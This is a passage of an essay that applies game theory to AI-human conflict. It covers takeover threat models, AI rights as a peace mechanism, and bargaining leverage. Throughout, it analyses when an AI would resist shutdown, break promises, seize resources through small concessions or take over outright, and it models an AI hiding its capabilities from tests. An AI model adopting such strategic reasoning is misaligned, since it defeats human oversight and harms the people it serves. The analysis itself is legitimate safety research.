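Economists have studied a similar problem in foreign investment. A government can seize a foreign company's factory, but it then loses the factories the company would have built later. In *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, Thomas and Worrall (1994) worked out which contracts can last without a court to enforce them. Under these contracts, investment starts below the efficient level and rises over time, sometimes approaching that level, while the company's expected future returns decline. The economist Raymond Vernon had named this pattern the obsolescing bargain in 1971.

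The falling returns help sustain the contract, because a government that expects better terms later has more to lose by seizing a factory now. People could offer an AI the same kind of deal, taking a large income early and a smaller one later. In the harbour example with S = 20, people who always claimed the maximum could claim 7.55 in year 0, 1.98 in year 10 and 0.04 in year 20. But Thomas and Worrall's contract lasts because the company always has another investment to make. People at the harbour contribute less each year, so they have less and less to reward the AI for waiting.

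Prajit Dutta's folk theorem for games in which the situation changes doesn't solve this problem. The theorem requires that the starting point make no difference in the long run. A certain and permanent decline meets that condition, but only because every starting point leads to a world in which people contribute nothing. To a very patient AI, the decades in which people were useful are a tiny part of the whole future.

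### Why the declining side may act first

People who foresee the seizure may act before it happens. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when both would do better to settle. One of his answers is that a state whose power is growing can't commit to being generous later. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism explains other kinds of war.

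Suppose the harbour earns 100 a year for two years, with no discounting. In year 1, people could try to shut the AI out for good, with a 90% chance of success. By year 2, the AI will be stronger and their chance will be only 10%. A conflict destroys a fifth of the earnings from then on, and the winner takes the rest.

| | People's total | AI's total |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in year 1 | 144 | 16 |
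| Peace, if the AI gives people 100, then 8 | 108 | 92 |
| Peace, if the AI gives people 100, then 50 | 150 | 50 |

Both sides prefer the last row to a conflict. But in year 2, people would have only a 10% chance of winning 80, so fighting would be worth 8 to them. The AI can therefore offer them 8, and they will accept. Even if it hands over everything in year 1, they end up with 108, so they do better by fighting at once. The AI would like to commit to paying 50 in year 2, but it has no way to do so.

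Tougher bargaining by people wouldn't be enough to keep the peace. The AI could get 72 by fighting in year 2, so people can't expect it to accept less, which leaves them at most 28 that year and 128 over both years. Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when the rising side's gain in power from one period to the next exceeds what the two sides save by not fighting. Here, what the AI can get by fighting rises from 16 to 72, a gain of 56, while the two sides save only 40 by not fighting.

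Over an unlimited future, a smaller shift is enough to cause war. If conflict destroys a fifth of everything and both sides are patient enough, war occurs in Powell's version of Fearon's model whenever the rising side's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, Krainin (2017) finds that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war, sometimes only after a delay.

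Both sides in the example understand each other's strength and intentions. As Fearon stresses, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and it may not expect to be attacked. The declining side also has a commitment problem. If people could bind themselves to fight in year 2 rather than accept 8, the AI would have to offer more, and they would have less reason to fight in year 1.

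Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this account doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the example, fighting solves it by assumption, because defeat is permanent. If people could only delay the AI's development by a few years, they would suffer the losses of the conflict and then face the same choice again.

Fearon also describes how the rising side can avoid an attack by limiting its new strength or transferring some of it to the other side. If people's chance of winning in year 2 were 55% instead of 10%, the AI would have to offer them 44 that year. Together with the 100 from year 1, that would match what they could get by fighting. The AI would end up with 56 instead of 16, so it would gain by growing more slowly.

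*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, applies the argument to a young AI that people could still shut down. They let it grow into a superintelligence in return for its promise of a large share of the universe's resources. Once it has grown, they can't punish it for breaking that promise. The essay adds a problem that the models of war leave out, which is that even if the AI could bind itself, people couldn't tell a binding promise from a false or mistaken one, much as a buyer who knows nothing about cars can't pick out the honest dealer. Mohseni also expects commitments to work best if people secure them while they still have leverage.

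### Losing ground without a fight

People may also give way a little at a time and never find fighting worthwhile. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which two sides bargain over territory that provides military strength. Each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. Yet if small concessions cause only small changes in strength, the sides never fight, because the rising side always demands just enough to leave the other indifferent between fighting and giving in.

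Suppose the AI starts with no share of the harbour, and its chance of winning a conflict always equals the share it controls. If δ = 0.95 and fighting costs four years of the harbour's full earnings, then under Fearon's equations the AI gains another 1% of the harbour each year. After eighty years, people still hold 20%. That share is worth as much as a fight would cost them, so the AI can demand all of it at once and they have no reason to refuse.

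Fighting becomes possible again if one concession abruptly changes the balance of power. Powell's example is conceding a mountain pass or a river; at the harbour, it might be the switch that controls the power supply. Powell finds that if conflict destroys a fifth of the benefits, the concession has to raise the AI's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points for fighting to become possible. An AI that could split its demands into small enough steps to avoid such a jump could take everything peacefully.

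### When nobody knows the date

A constant risk that people's contribution will end harms the agreement less than a known end date, and people probably won't know exactly when they will become dispensable. Suppose their work is worth 10 a year, with a 5% chance each year that it will be worth nothing from the next year on. With δ = 0.95 and S = 20, the largest yearly claim that the AI will honour in the meantime is about 8.0, compared with 8.5 if the contribution were permanent. If the yearly chance is 50%, the AI will still honour a claim of up to 3.75.

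According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, cooperation becomes possible when the number of rounds is even slightly short of common knowledge. But under this result, as under the folk theorem, cooperation can't give a player less than its minmax payoff. When the unknown year arrives, the AI takes the land at once. If the chance of that is 5% each year, it happens after twenty years on average.

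The protection also depends on the chance of another round staying high. In an example by Benoît and Krishna, that chance starts near 1 and falls towards one half. Each player gets 2 a round from cooperation and nothing from mutual defection. If a betrayal yields 5, the players never cooperate, even if the chance falls so slowly that they are extremely patient at the start. If it yields 4, a slow enough fall allows any outcome above the minmax payoffs. When the chance is one half, future cooperation is worth 2, which is enough to offset the extra 2 from a betrayal that yields 4 but not the extra 3 from one that yields 5. If dispensability is becoming more likely every year, whether an agreement can hold therefore depends on how likely dispensability will eventually become, as well as how likely it is now.

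Uncertainty helps much less if only people are uncertain. An AI that has privately tested its replacements for the dockers may know that this is the last year their work will be useful. It can then take the land while people are still turning up for work in the hope of another year.

Hidden progress also makes it harder for people to act early. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, discusses an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that preventive war requires some uncertainty, because when a state can clearly see its rival building up, the threat of an early attack deters the build-up. People who could see exactly how close an AI was to replacing them could likewise threaten to stop it at a stated point. Without that knowledge, they may act when the AI is still years from replacing them, or wait until they can no longer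 stop it.

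## A model of peace through trade between humans and AIs

If people and AIs both gained enough from trading with each other, neither side might want to lose that trade by going to war. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, build a formal model of this idea. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI with these rights could get much of what it wants by trading, and would lose that trade if it attacked. In the harbour's terms, the scheme relies on people's contribution, g.

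### Why both sides attack

The model has two players, humans and AIs, whose goals partly conflict. Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If an AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, a replacement with an 80% overlap is worth much more to the company, so the company has a reason to switch the old AI off or retrain it. The AI has a reason to resist, because it couldn't pursue its goals afterward. Governments would probably help the company stop the AI from resisting.

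Each player can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other for good, or ignore the other. Humans' payoff comes first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

A successful attacker takes the resources that the loser would have used, although the war destroys some of them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has nothing more to lose.

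### A right not to be shut down

Even if the law forbade companies to delete their AIs, a company could still make its AI work for it, and could give most of its computers to a newer model. Salib and Goldstein suppose that people then get 3,500 by exploiting an obedient AI, which gets 1,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by rebelling, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

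This peace is fragile. If the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent were 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to divide with an obedient AI. They would have to give it more than 1,000 to stop it rebelling, which would leave them with less than 3,000, so no version of the right would satisfy both sides.

The AI also has little reason to believe that people will keep respecting the right. People lose whatever the right gives the AI, so they would gain by repealing it later. An AI that expects a repeal does better to attack first, and people who expect that attack do better to strike before the AI does. If the AI is growing stronger, people also have the motive for early war that Fearon described.

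### Many trades worth 3 each

Unlike such a right, a contract benefits both sides. In the model, a seller has goods worth 1 to the seller and 6 to the buyer, and the price is 3. If both keep the bargain, each ends up with 3. Without a trade, each has 1. But a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, so without a court this is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the first section. If a court makes the cheater pay damages and legal costs, cheating yields only 2, and both sides do better by keeping their word.

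People and AIs could make many such bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in return for time on someone's computers. The AI would need property rights too, or its owner could take what it earned. It would also need the right to sue over deliberate damage, or people could dictate terms by threatening to destroy it.

A contract not to attack would be useless, since the winner of a war could ignore the courts or destroy them. As Salib says in episode 44 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), "If all the judges are dead, what court are you going to go to?" Courts can enforce individual sales only while there is peace, so the peace itself has to be self-enforcing.

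Trade can keep the peace between humans and AIs, according to Salib and Goldstein, because the two sides can trade many times but can fight only one war. In each round of their model, both sides choose between trading and attacking, and an attack ends the game. Each trade earns each side 3, so it takes 1,667 trades for a side's total to exceed what an attacker gets, at 5,001.

Filan asked Salib whether reputation could replace contract law here. Salib answered that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly, and that large transactions between strangers also need courts. This is a good reason to think courts would increase the volume of trade. But neither a court nor the threat of a bad reputation would restrain an AI that was strong enough to overthrow the court and no longer needed its customers.

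### What discounting changes

The figure of 1,667 rounds is calculated without discounting, so a trade in the distant future counts as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein state in a footnote that discounting would in general just mean that more rounds were needed, but this is true only if the players are very patient. Trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), like permanent cooperation in the first section's example, except that δ is now the discount factor per round. No number of rounds can take the total above this limit.

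| δ per round | Value of trading for ever | Rounds until trade is worth more than 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | never |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | never |
| 0.99 | 300 | never |

Peace therefore requires δ to be at least 0.9994. How patient an AI must be to meet that threshold depends on how often the players trade. Salib told Filan to imagine people and AIs choosing between war and commerce every day. A daily factor of 0.9994 is only about 0.80 a year, so an AI with a yearly factor of 0.95 would easily be patient enough. It would value a daily trade worth 3 at about 21,300 over the whole future. If the trades happened only once a year, the same AI would value them at 60 and attack.

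The payoffs are only illustrative, as Salib and Goldstein point out, so the general condition matters more than any one threshold. If a round of trade is worth g, trading for ever is worth g/(1 − δ), and peace requires

δ ≥ 1 − g/5,000.

As g falls, the δ needed for peace rises towards 1, and when g is zero, no δ below 1 is enough, as at the harbour. The AI attacks before people become useless. For example, with daily trades and a yearly discount factor of 0.95, peace fails if g settles below about 0.70, which is 23% of its original value of 3.

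Salib and Goldstein expect trade to make both sides richer over time, and growth raises the limit. At δ = 0.9995, trading forever is worth 6,000 if every trade is worth the same, but about 15,000 if each is worth 0.03% more than the last. If each is worth 0.03% less, the total is about 3,750, and the AI attacks at once. So the scheme depends heavily on whether people's contribution is growing or shrinking.

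### An attacker who keeps past gains

The model also makes an attacker give up everything it earned before the attack. An AI that earns 3,000 from a thousand trades and then attacks ends up with 5,000, not 8,000. This is hard to justify, because one of the AIs Salib and Goldstein imagine wants above all to discover prime numbers, and starting a war wouldn't undo its earlier discoveries.

The assumption matters most in the paper's appendix, which works through a game of exactly three rounds. In each round, a player gets 10 for attacking a peaceful opponent, 2 if both attack, and 4 if both honour a contract. Three trades therefore yield 12, more than the 10 from attacking. But an AI that keeps its earnings can trade twice and then attack, for a total of 4 + 4 + 10 = 18.

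People can do the same, so both attack in the third round and get 2 each from it. Trading in the second round is then worth 4 + 2 = 6, while attacking is worth 10. The same is true of the first round, so both attack immediately and end up with 2 each instead of 12. For trade to continue in the last round, a war would have to destroy at least three-quarters of what the attacker had already gained. A war might destroy that much if the gains were factories and data centres in a war zone, but it couldn't destroy anything the attacker had already used up.

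Elsewhere in the article, Salib and Goldstein state that cooperation emerges only if the number of rounds isn't fixed in advance. But in the appendix's model, cooperation emerges with a fixed number of rounds, only because attackers lose their past earnings.

If the game has no known end, letting attackers keep these earnings leaves the patience threshold at 0.9994. The AI keeps its past earnings whether or not it attacks, so in every round it compares the value of future trade with the 5,000 it would gain by attacking. As in Telser's account, a long history of profitable trade therefore doesn't make the next round any safer.

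### Fear of being attacked first

War remains an equilibrium even when trade is worth more than an attack, because a side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by offering to trade. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate only if the other will.

How much trust peace needs depends on the value of future trade, V. If an AI thinks people will trade with probability q and attack otherwise, trading is worth qV to it and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). Trading is better if

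q > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

At V = 5,001, just past the point where trade becomes worth more than attack, the AI has to put the probability that people won't attack above 99.9%. That threshold falls to 50% at V = 6,000 and to about 6% at V = 21,300.

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade is also the "risk-dominant" choice, meaning the better one for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to trade or attack. This requires V to exceed 6,000, which takes over 2,000 undiscounted trades, not 1,667. In their three-round game the two choices tie, because each is worth 6 at even odds. They accept that the players would need more help to coordinate if the payoffs were closer or the players doubted each other's rationality.

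They suggest granting the rights early, while AIs are still too weak to threaten anyone. People could take everything a weak AI produces, so sharing the gains would be a real sacrifice and would show that they intend to cooperate.

Economic dependence could also make peace possible in the original game, without repeated trade. Suppose the AI relied on people to run its power stations, so that it would get only 2,500 by attacking them. It would then do better by leaving peaceful people alone, which would get it 3,000. But the dependence has to be mutual. If people relied on the AI but the AI didn't rely on them, it would still get 5,000 by attacking. People would foresee this and attack as well.

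### Which AIs would have a reason to trade

Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AIs of "moderate power", roughly human-level with a wide margin on either side. People can control weaker AIs without giving them rights. They concede that "[w]e are dead either way" if the first candidates for rights are already strong enough to reliably defeat humanity.

They also argue that if people have nothing to offer, AIs would do best to seize their resources, and the proposed rights would not keep people safe. Trading those resources would only postpone this, since people can sell a power station or a piece of land only once. Long-term peace therefore depends on people's labour.

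They reply that this point may be far off, because even an AI that was better at every task could gain by hiring people and saving its own scarce resources for more valuable work. They also argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to win without risk or much damage to what it wanted to seize. In the interview with Filan, Salib observed that the United States could take Guatemala's natural resources with little military difficulty but buys Guatemalan coffee instead. The example shows that a much stronger party may prefer trade, though Guatemala still sells something Americans want.

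Filan objected that both sides might foresee AIs outgrowing their need for people, and fight early. Salib agreed that if useful trade were predictably going to end in the near future, the conflict would probably happen now. For peace to hold, both sides have to believe that trade might continue indefinitely. If it eventually won't, Salib raised the possibility of leaving the question unexamined and hoping that the AIs don't work out the answer either. That seems unlikely to last, since AIs that hired people would know what those people's work was worth.

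In a later episode, *48* (Filan, 2026), Guive Assadi also argues for giving AIs property rights. Assadi distinguishes this proposal from Salib and Goldstein's, in which AIs would still want to employ people for jobs such as maintaining data centres.

### Duties that come with the rights

The rights themselves could make AIs stop needing people sooner. Salib and Goldstein describe how a moderately powerful AI might keep the peace, save its earnings, and spend them on becoming strong enough to attack safely. People would then be certain to lose a war that they might have won earlier.

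To prevent this, the law could ban AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, or from buying weapons and political influence. It could even ban them from getting better at tasks that people still do more efficiently. AIs might have to record how they use computing power and give regulators copies of themselves. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any general right to privacy, self-improvement or reproduction.

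An AI with income and property has something to lose, so fines could deter it. Salib and Goldstein would base each fine on how much the offence helped the AI escape control, since the offence may not have caused any harm yet. But their model limits how large a fine can be. If future trade is worth 6,000 to an AI and attacking is worth 5,000, the AI will attack rather than pay a fine of more than 1,000. An AI would therefore be most likely to resist fines for the offences that bring it closest to escaping control, because those fines would be the largest.

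### Whether people would keep their side

Drescher (2025) defended the scheme in *Beyond Control* on an online forum, where a reader, tobycrisford, asked why people would respect an AI's contracts any more than its right not to be shut down. If AIs became very rich, the reader argued, people could pass a law to confiscate their wealth. Drescher replied that after enough rounds of trade, people would lose more than they gained by breaking the arrangement, and that blockchain technology could make the wealth hard to seize.

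The reply is right that contracts give people a reason to keep their word that a shutdown ban doesn't, since people profit from each trade. But only future gains discourage people from breaking a contract, and the AI's savings increase the temptation to break it. Suppose δ = 0.9995, so that future trade is worth 6,000 to people, and the AI saves all 3 it earns each round. After 2,000 rounds it has saved 6,000. From then on, people would gain by taking the savings, even if the AI never traded with them again. The same reasoning applies to an AI that could take people's savings.

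*Against Coercion* (2026) relies on a different kind of property. It proposes that AIs should own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers they need to exist. An AI whose existence was secure would then risk and lose too much in a violent takeover for it to be worthwhile. Such ownership is close to a right not to be shut down, so people might be tempted to revoke it, as they might that right. It would also protect people only as long as AIs still had too much to lose from a takeover.

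### When a takeover pays in every later round

In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attack yields a fixed 5,000, so patience makes peace easier to sustain. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reaches the opposite result by giving the AI a lasting benefit from taking over. The AI earns a reward every round until people shut it down. It can also take over, and a takeover always succeeds. Taking over uses up that round and may carry a one-off penalty, but no one can shut the AI down afterwards.

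If the chance of a shutdown is 1% per round and δ = 0.99, staying peaceful is worth about 50 rounds' reward to the AI, and taking over is worth 99 minus any extra loss from the takeover. The AI takes over unless that loss exceeds about 49 rounds' reward. At δ = 0.9, staying peaceful is worth about 9.2 and taking over at most 9, so the less patient AI keeps the peace even if a takeover brings no extra loss. Saklakov also proves that if the AI loses nothing at all by attempting a takeover, no peaceful equilibrium is stable, because people who understand this will try to shut it down first.

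People contribute nothing in this model, since the AI earns the same reward without them. If they supplied at least 49% of its reward, and it would lose that share by taking over, they could keep the peace at δ = 0.99 even if it lost nothing else. They could also remove its motive for a takeover by never shutting it down. Peace would then be worth 100 rounds' reward to the AI, and a takeover 99. But an AI that could also seize property worth more than one round's reward would still take over.

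## A bargaining model of how much leverage humans need

Salib and Goldstein's model compares peace with war, but people might accept a bad peace simply because war would be worse. Mohseni therefore works out how much leverage humans need for their bargain with AIs to leave them at least as well off as they were before AI existed.

### Two ways to judge a bargain

Suppose a fishing village earns 100 a year until a shipping company opens a port next door. If the villagers reject the company's terms, the port's traffic will ruin half their catch, so they will accept any offer above 50. If they settle for 60, both sides do better than they would without a deal, but the villagers are 40 a year worse off than before the company came.

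In bargaining theory, 50 is the villagers' disagreement point, meaning what they get if the talks fail. Their baseline is 100, which is what they would have if the other party didn't exist. Bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point, since it can refuse any offer worth less. If people's talks with an AI failed, they could lose through war, but they would also lose if the AI outbid them for land, energy and materials.

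### The parts of the model

The world has one unit of resources. People get a share x of it, and the AI gets the rest.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| κ | Capability | What the AI produces towards its own goal from each unit of resources |
| θ | Independence | The fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without people's help |
| γ | The AI's cost of conflict | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
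| L | People's cost of conflict | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people lose if bargaining fails |
| p | Bargaining power | How far the AI can tilt the split its way, from 0 to 1 |
| α | Alignment | The weight the AI puts on people's payoff, from 0 to 1 |

People can help the AI only if they get enough resources to keep workers, institutions and infrastructure going. The AI produces κ(1 − x) with their help and only θ times as much without it, so it doesn't need them when θ = 1.

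People's payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of resources and s is how productive resources are in human hands. The payoff rises with x, but by less and less. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their baseline payoff b_H was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. AI raises s, so people can reach the same payoff with a smaller share. The share that restores their old standard of living is x_h, which is one tenth when s = 10.

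### How much leverage is enough

Take an AI that doesn't care about people, so that α is zero. If it leaves them a share x in return for their help, it produces κ(1 − x). If bargaining fails, it has all the resources, but it works without help and suffers whatever damage people can do, which leaves it with κ(θ − γ). It prefers the agreement if x is less than 1 − θ + γ. People need more than x_h to beat their baseline, so both sides can be satisfied only if

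x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

This is the core of Mohseni's first proposition. The right-hand side is people's leverage, which combines the AI's dependence on them (1 − θ) and the damage they can do (γ). In the harbour example, κ(1 − θ) is people's contribution g, and κγ is the cost c they can impose. The repeated game gave the same limit for a very patient AI, which would never give up more than g + c.

The table applies the condition at s = 10, where people need a share of 0.1.

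| Independence θ | Cost of conflict γ | Largest share the AI would accept | People's payoff at that share | Compared with the baseline of 0.632 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.993 | above |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.777 | above |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.393 | below |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.865 | above |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.393 | below |

In the last row, the AI needs nothing from people, but they can destroy 5% of what it could produce. The AI will give up at most 5% of the resources to avoid that, which is less than the 10% that people need. People might do better by refusing. If they would lose only a fifth of their old payoff in a breakdown, refusing leaves them with 0.506, which is still below the baseline but enough to rule out an agreement.

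### Where capability matters

Capability κ doesn't appear in the condition. Suppose θ is 0.7 and people can't do any damage. At κ = 10, the AI produces 7 alone, and also 7 with people's help if it leaves them 30% of the resources. At κ = 1,000, both figures are 700. The AI is a hundred times more capable, but it will still give up as much as 30% of the resources for people's help, because its gain from that help has grown in proportion to what it can produce alone.

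Capability matters again if the damage people can do stays fixed, because γ then falls as κ rises. If people can destroy 5 units of the AI's output, γ is 0.5 at κ = 10 but only 0.005 at κ = 1,000. If the AI is fully independent and people still need a tenth of the resources, they can no longer stay above their baseline once κ reaches 50.

More capable AIs will probably also be more independent, but Mohseni assumes this rather than deriving it. The assumption would hold if AI could do all the work people do and robots could build and maintain the computers. If new tasks for people kept appearing, θ might never reach 1.

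### Why being needed may not be enough

When the condition holds, some bargain would suit both sides, but they may settle on a different one. Mohseni predicts the outcome with the Nash bargaining solution, which is the split that maximises the AI's gain over its disagreement point, raised to the power p, multiplied by people's gain over theirs, raised to the power 1 − p. Here p is the AI's bargaining power, which covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to make commitments.

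In the next table, the AI can produce nothing without people (θ = 0), and people can work only if they get at least 5% of the resources. People would lose half their old payoff if bargaining failed, and s is 10.

| AI's bargaining power p | People's share | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 39% | 0.98 |
| 0.85 | 13% | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 8% | 0.54 |
| close to 1 | 5% | 0.39 |

In the last two rows, people fall below their baseline even though the AI couldn't do anything without them. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power pays them only enough to keep them working or to stop them refusing, whichever is more. An employer with no rivals could hold wages down in the same way, however valuable the work was.

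Mohseni also models a path on which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together with the amount people would lose in a conflict. People need a third of the resources to meet their baseline. A good bargain remains possible until θ reaches about 0.67, but people fall below their baseline at about 0.34, when the AI would still lose two thirds of its productivity without them.

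AIs competing for human partners would bid people's share up to 1 − θ but no further, so at θ = 0.95 even fierce competition would get people only 5%. Competition between people lowers their share, since an AI that can buy the same input from several groups can hold each group to that group's disagreement point.

### How much an independent AI has to care

At θ = 1 and γ = 0, people have no leverage, so they depend on the AI's care. Leaving them x_h reduces the AI's output by κx_h, which it weights at 1 − α. It gives people a payoff of b_H, which it weights at α. The AI is better off sharing only if the second amount is larger, so alignment has to be at least

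κx_h/(κx_h + b_H).

This is Mohseni's third proposition, and it holds however the two sides bargain. An AI with all the bargaining power needs to care about people even more, because it gives them resources only as long as it values the next unit more in their hands than in its own, and each additional unit benefits them less.

| Capability κ | Minimum alignment, s = 10 | Required if the AI has all the bargaining power, s = 10 | Minimum alignment if s equals κ |
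|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.61 |

In the last column, human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability, so people need a hundredth of the resources at κ = 100 and a thousandth at κ = 1,000. The output the AI gives up for them, κx_h, stays at 1, so the minimum stops rising.

The figures for α also depend on the units. If the AI's output were measured in thousands, a κ of 1,000 would become 1, and the minimum α for the same AI would fall from 0.994 to 0.14. Mohseni therefore concludes only that, in any fixed units, the required alignment approaches 1 if κx_h keeps growing.

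An AI might also have learned to care about a stand-in for people's welfare, such as their reported satisfaction. If their real payoff gets only half the weight in that measure, the minimum at κ = 100 rises from 0.94 to 0.97.

### Stopping before the AI becomes independent

People who foresee losing their leverage might stop the AI's development while they still can. Mohseni models this choice with two periods. After the first period, people can halt development and keep the current agreement for good. If they let development continue, the two sides bargain again once the AI is stronger.

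Suppose an uncaring AI has a capability of 2, still depends heavily on people and has little bargaining power. With the other numbers from Mohseni's example, people get 62% of the resources and a payoff of 0.84, and the AI produces 0.76. In the second period its capability would be 100, it would be fully independent, and people would lose 80% of their old payoff if bargaining failed. Because the AI would have no reason to leave them anything, they would end up with about 0.13, so they halt.

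This is a large loss for the AI. Thanks to their higher productivity, people would need only 19% of the resources in the second period to match their payoff of 0.84. If the AI could commit to leaving them that much, it would produce 81 instead of 0.76. As in Fearon's account of war, the two sides miss a deal that both would prefer because the rising side can't credibly promise to honor it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that such commitment problems are especially likely between humans and AI.

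Partial alignment can make halting more common. Mohseni varied the AI's second-period independence and bargaining power across 1,681 combinations, and counted those in which people halt even though both sides could have gained from continuing. People did so in 65% of combinations with an uncaring AI, 86% at α = 0.8, 43% at 0.99, and none at 0.998 or above. At α = 0.8, the AI already gives people everything in the first period, so they have more to lose by letting it grow.

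People also have to know when to stop development. If they would stop developing any AI they knew was highly capable, a capable AI does better by hiding its ability. Suppose continued development is worth 10 to the AI and tests would catch it hiding 30% of the time. It then hides if the effort lowers its payoff by less than 7. An aligned AI would do the same, so a failed attempt to hide wouldn't show that the AI was misaligned. This result requires capable AIs to be rare enough that people keep developing an AI that appears weak.

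### The case that people will be cheap to keep

The economics writer Matthew Barnett expects a better outcome. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) supports giving AIs legal rights. In an exchange below the essay, Barnett and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discuss what happens later, when people matter less to the economy. Barnett argues that as people lose influence, it becomes easier for AIs to harm them but also less important to do so. For example, hunter-gatherers hardly ever stand in the way of anyone's plans today. If hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

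Barnett considers the objection that people might end up like wild animals, which die when someone clears a forest even though no one sees them as a threat. He gives three reasons to expect otherwise. People can negotiate and make agreements even if they add little to output. AIs may protect less capable agents because they expect to be overtaken one day. And people might enhance their abilities, or move their minds onto computers, to keep up.

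The first of these reasons is weak without leverage, because being able to make an agreement doesn't give the other side a reason to want one or to keep it. Enhancement is more promising, since it could keep θ below 1 if enhanced people could do something AIs couldn't do as well for themselves.

Earlier in the exchange, Barnett had cited Fearon to argue that wars between rational parties come from failures of bargaining, not from different values alone. Byrnes objected that a negotiated settlement could amount to extortion, because over time AIs would risk less in a war and people would have less to offer. Eventually, the "negotiated solution" could be that people are allowed to die painlessly if they don't resist. In Mohseni's terms, people's disagreement point (what they get if there is no deal) keeps falling, so they get a worse deal.

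Barnett answered that extortion might occur but would probably not leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. He thought people could still secure something like a comfortable retirement, though he acknowledged that he hadn't fully defended this view. He uses the same baseline as Mohseni's model, so they disagree only about whether people would get enough of the new wealth to reach it. In the model, new wealth reduces the share that people need but doesn't ensure that they get it. At s = 10, a tenth of the resources would restore people's old standard of living, but an independent AI that neither cares about them nor fears them would still not give them that tenth.

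In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to push wages down, perhaps below what people need to survive, but expect people to live well on investments, rents and government transfers. If automation raised output tenfold and US tax revenue grew in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They compare this future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month.

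Qatari citizens don't depend on the migrants' goodwill, however, because the Qatari state controls the police, the courts and the gas fields. The comparison fits a future in which people keep that kind of control. The tax calculation shows how much a government could pay if AIs and their owners went on paying taxes. Neither shows why an AI would pay if it could refuse.

### Whether AI goals are insatiable

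The argument that AIs would give up little by keeping people alive is much stronger if they care about people a little. According to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would reduce the resources the AI could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

Suppose a billionth of all resources were also enough to restore people's old standard of living, which is more demanding than survival. At κ = 1,000, the minimum alignment would then be about 0.0000016 instead of 0.994. But at α = 0 the AI would not give up even a billionth, and *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accepts that industrial expansion would drive people extinct if the AI had no motive to spare them. The share is also tiny only relative to the resources of space. While an AI's economy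 is confined to Earth, the land and energy people use are a large part of what it could have.

If capability can grow without limit, even a billionth doesn't keep the minimum low, because it climbs back to 0.61 at κ = 1 billion and to 0.999 at κ = 1 trillion. Mohseni's conclusion that AIs would need near-perfect alignment therefore depends on what he calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as an AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from one more unit of resources grows without bound relative to what that unit is worth to people who are just at their baseline.

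This premise combines two claims. The first is that the AI can always use more resources, which is plausible for any open-ended goal. Barnett's example of an unaligned AI is one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He argues that at a roughly human level of ability it would buy or make them lawfully, since theft could get it imprisoned or switched off. If it later became powerful enough to ignore that risk, it would have a use for people's land as factory sites, even if the people were no obstacle.

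The other claim is that the AI's uses for resources grow faster than people's needs shrink. Mohseni argues that people will always need some land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce the amounts only so far. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that an AI's use for each extra unit keeps growing. An AI with a limited task might need only 80% of the resources. It would have no use for the last tenth, and the slightest care for people would be enough for it to leave them that tenth.

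To see how much depends on the premise that the value of the AI's output rises with capability, Mohseni solved the model with and without it at 16,384 parameter combinations.

| | Output value rises with capability | Output value doesn't rise |
|---|---|---|
| People stay above their baseline without any care | 37% | 37% |
| They need alignment below 0.9 | 21% | 63% |
| They need alignment of 0.9 or more | 42% | none |

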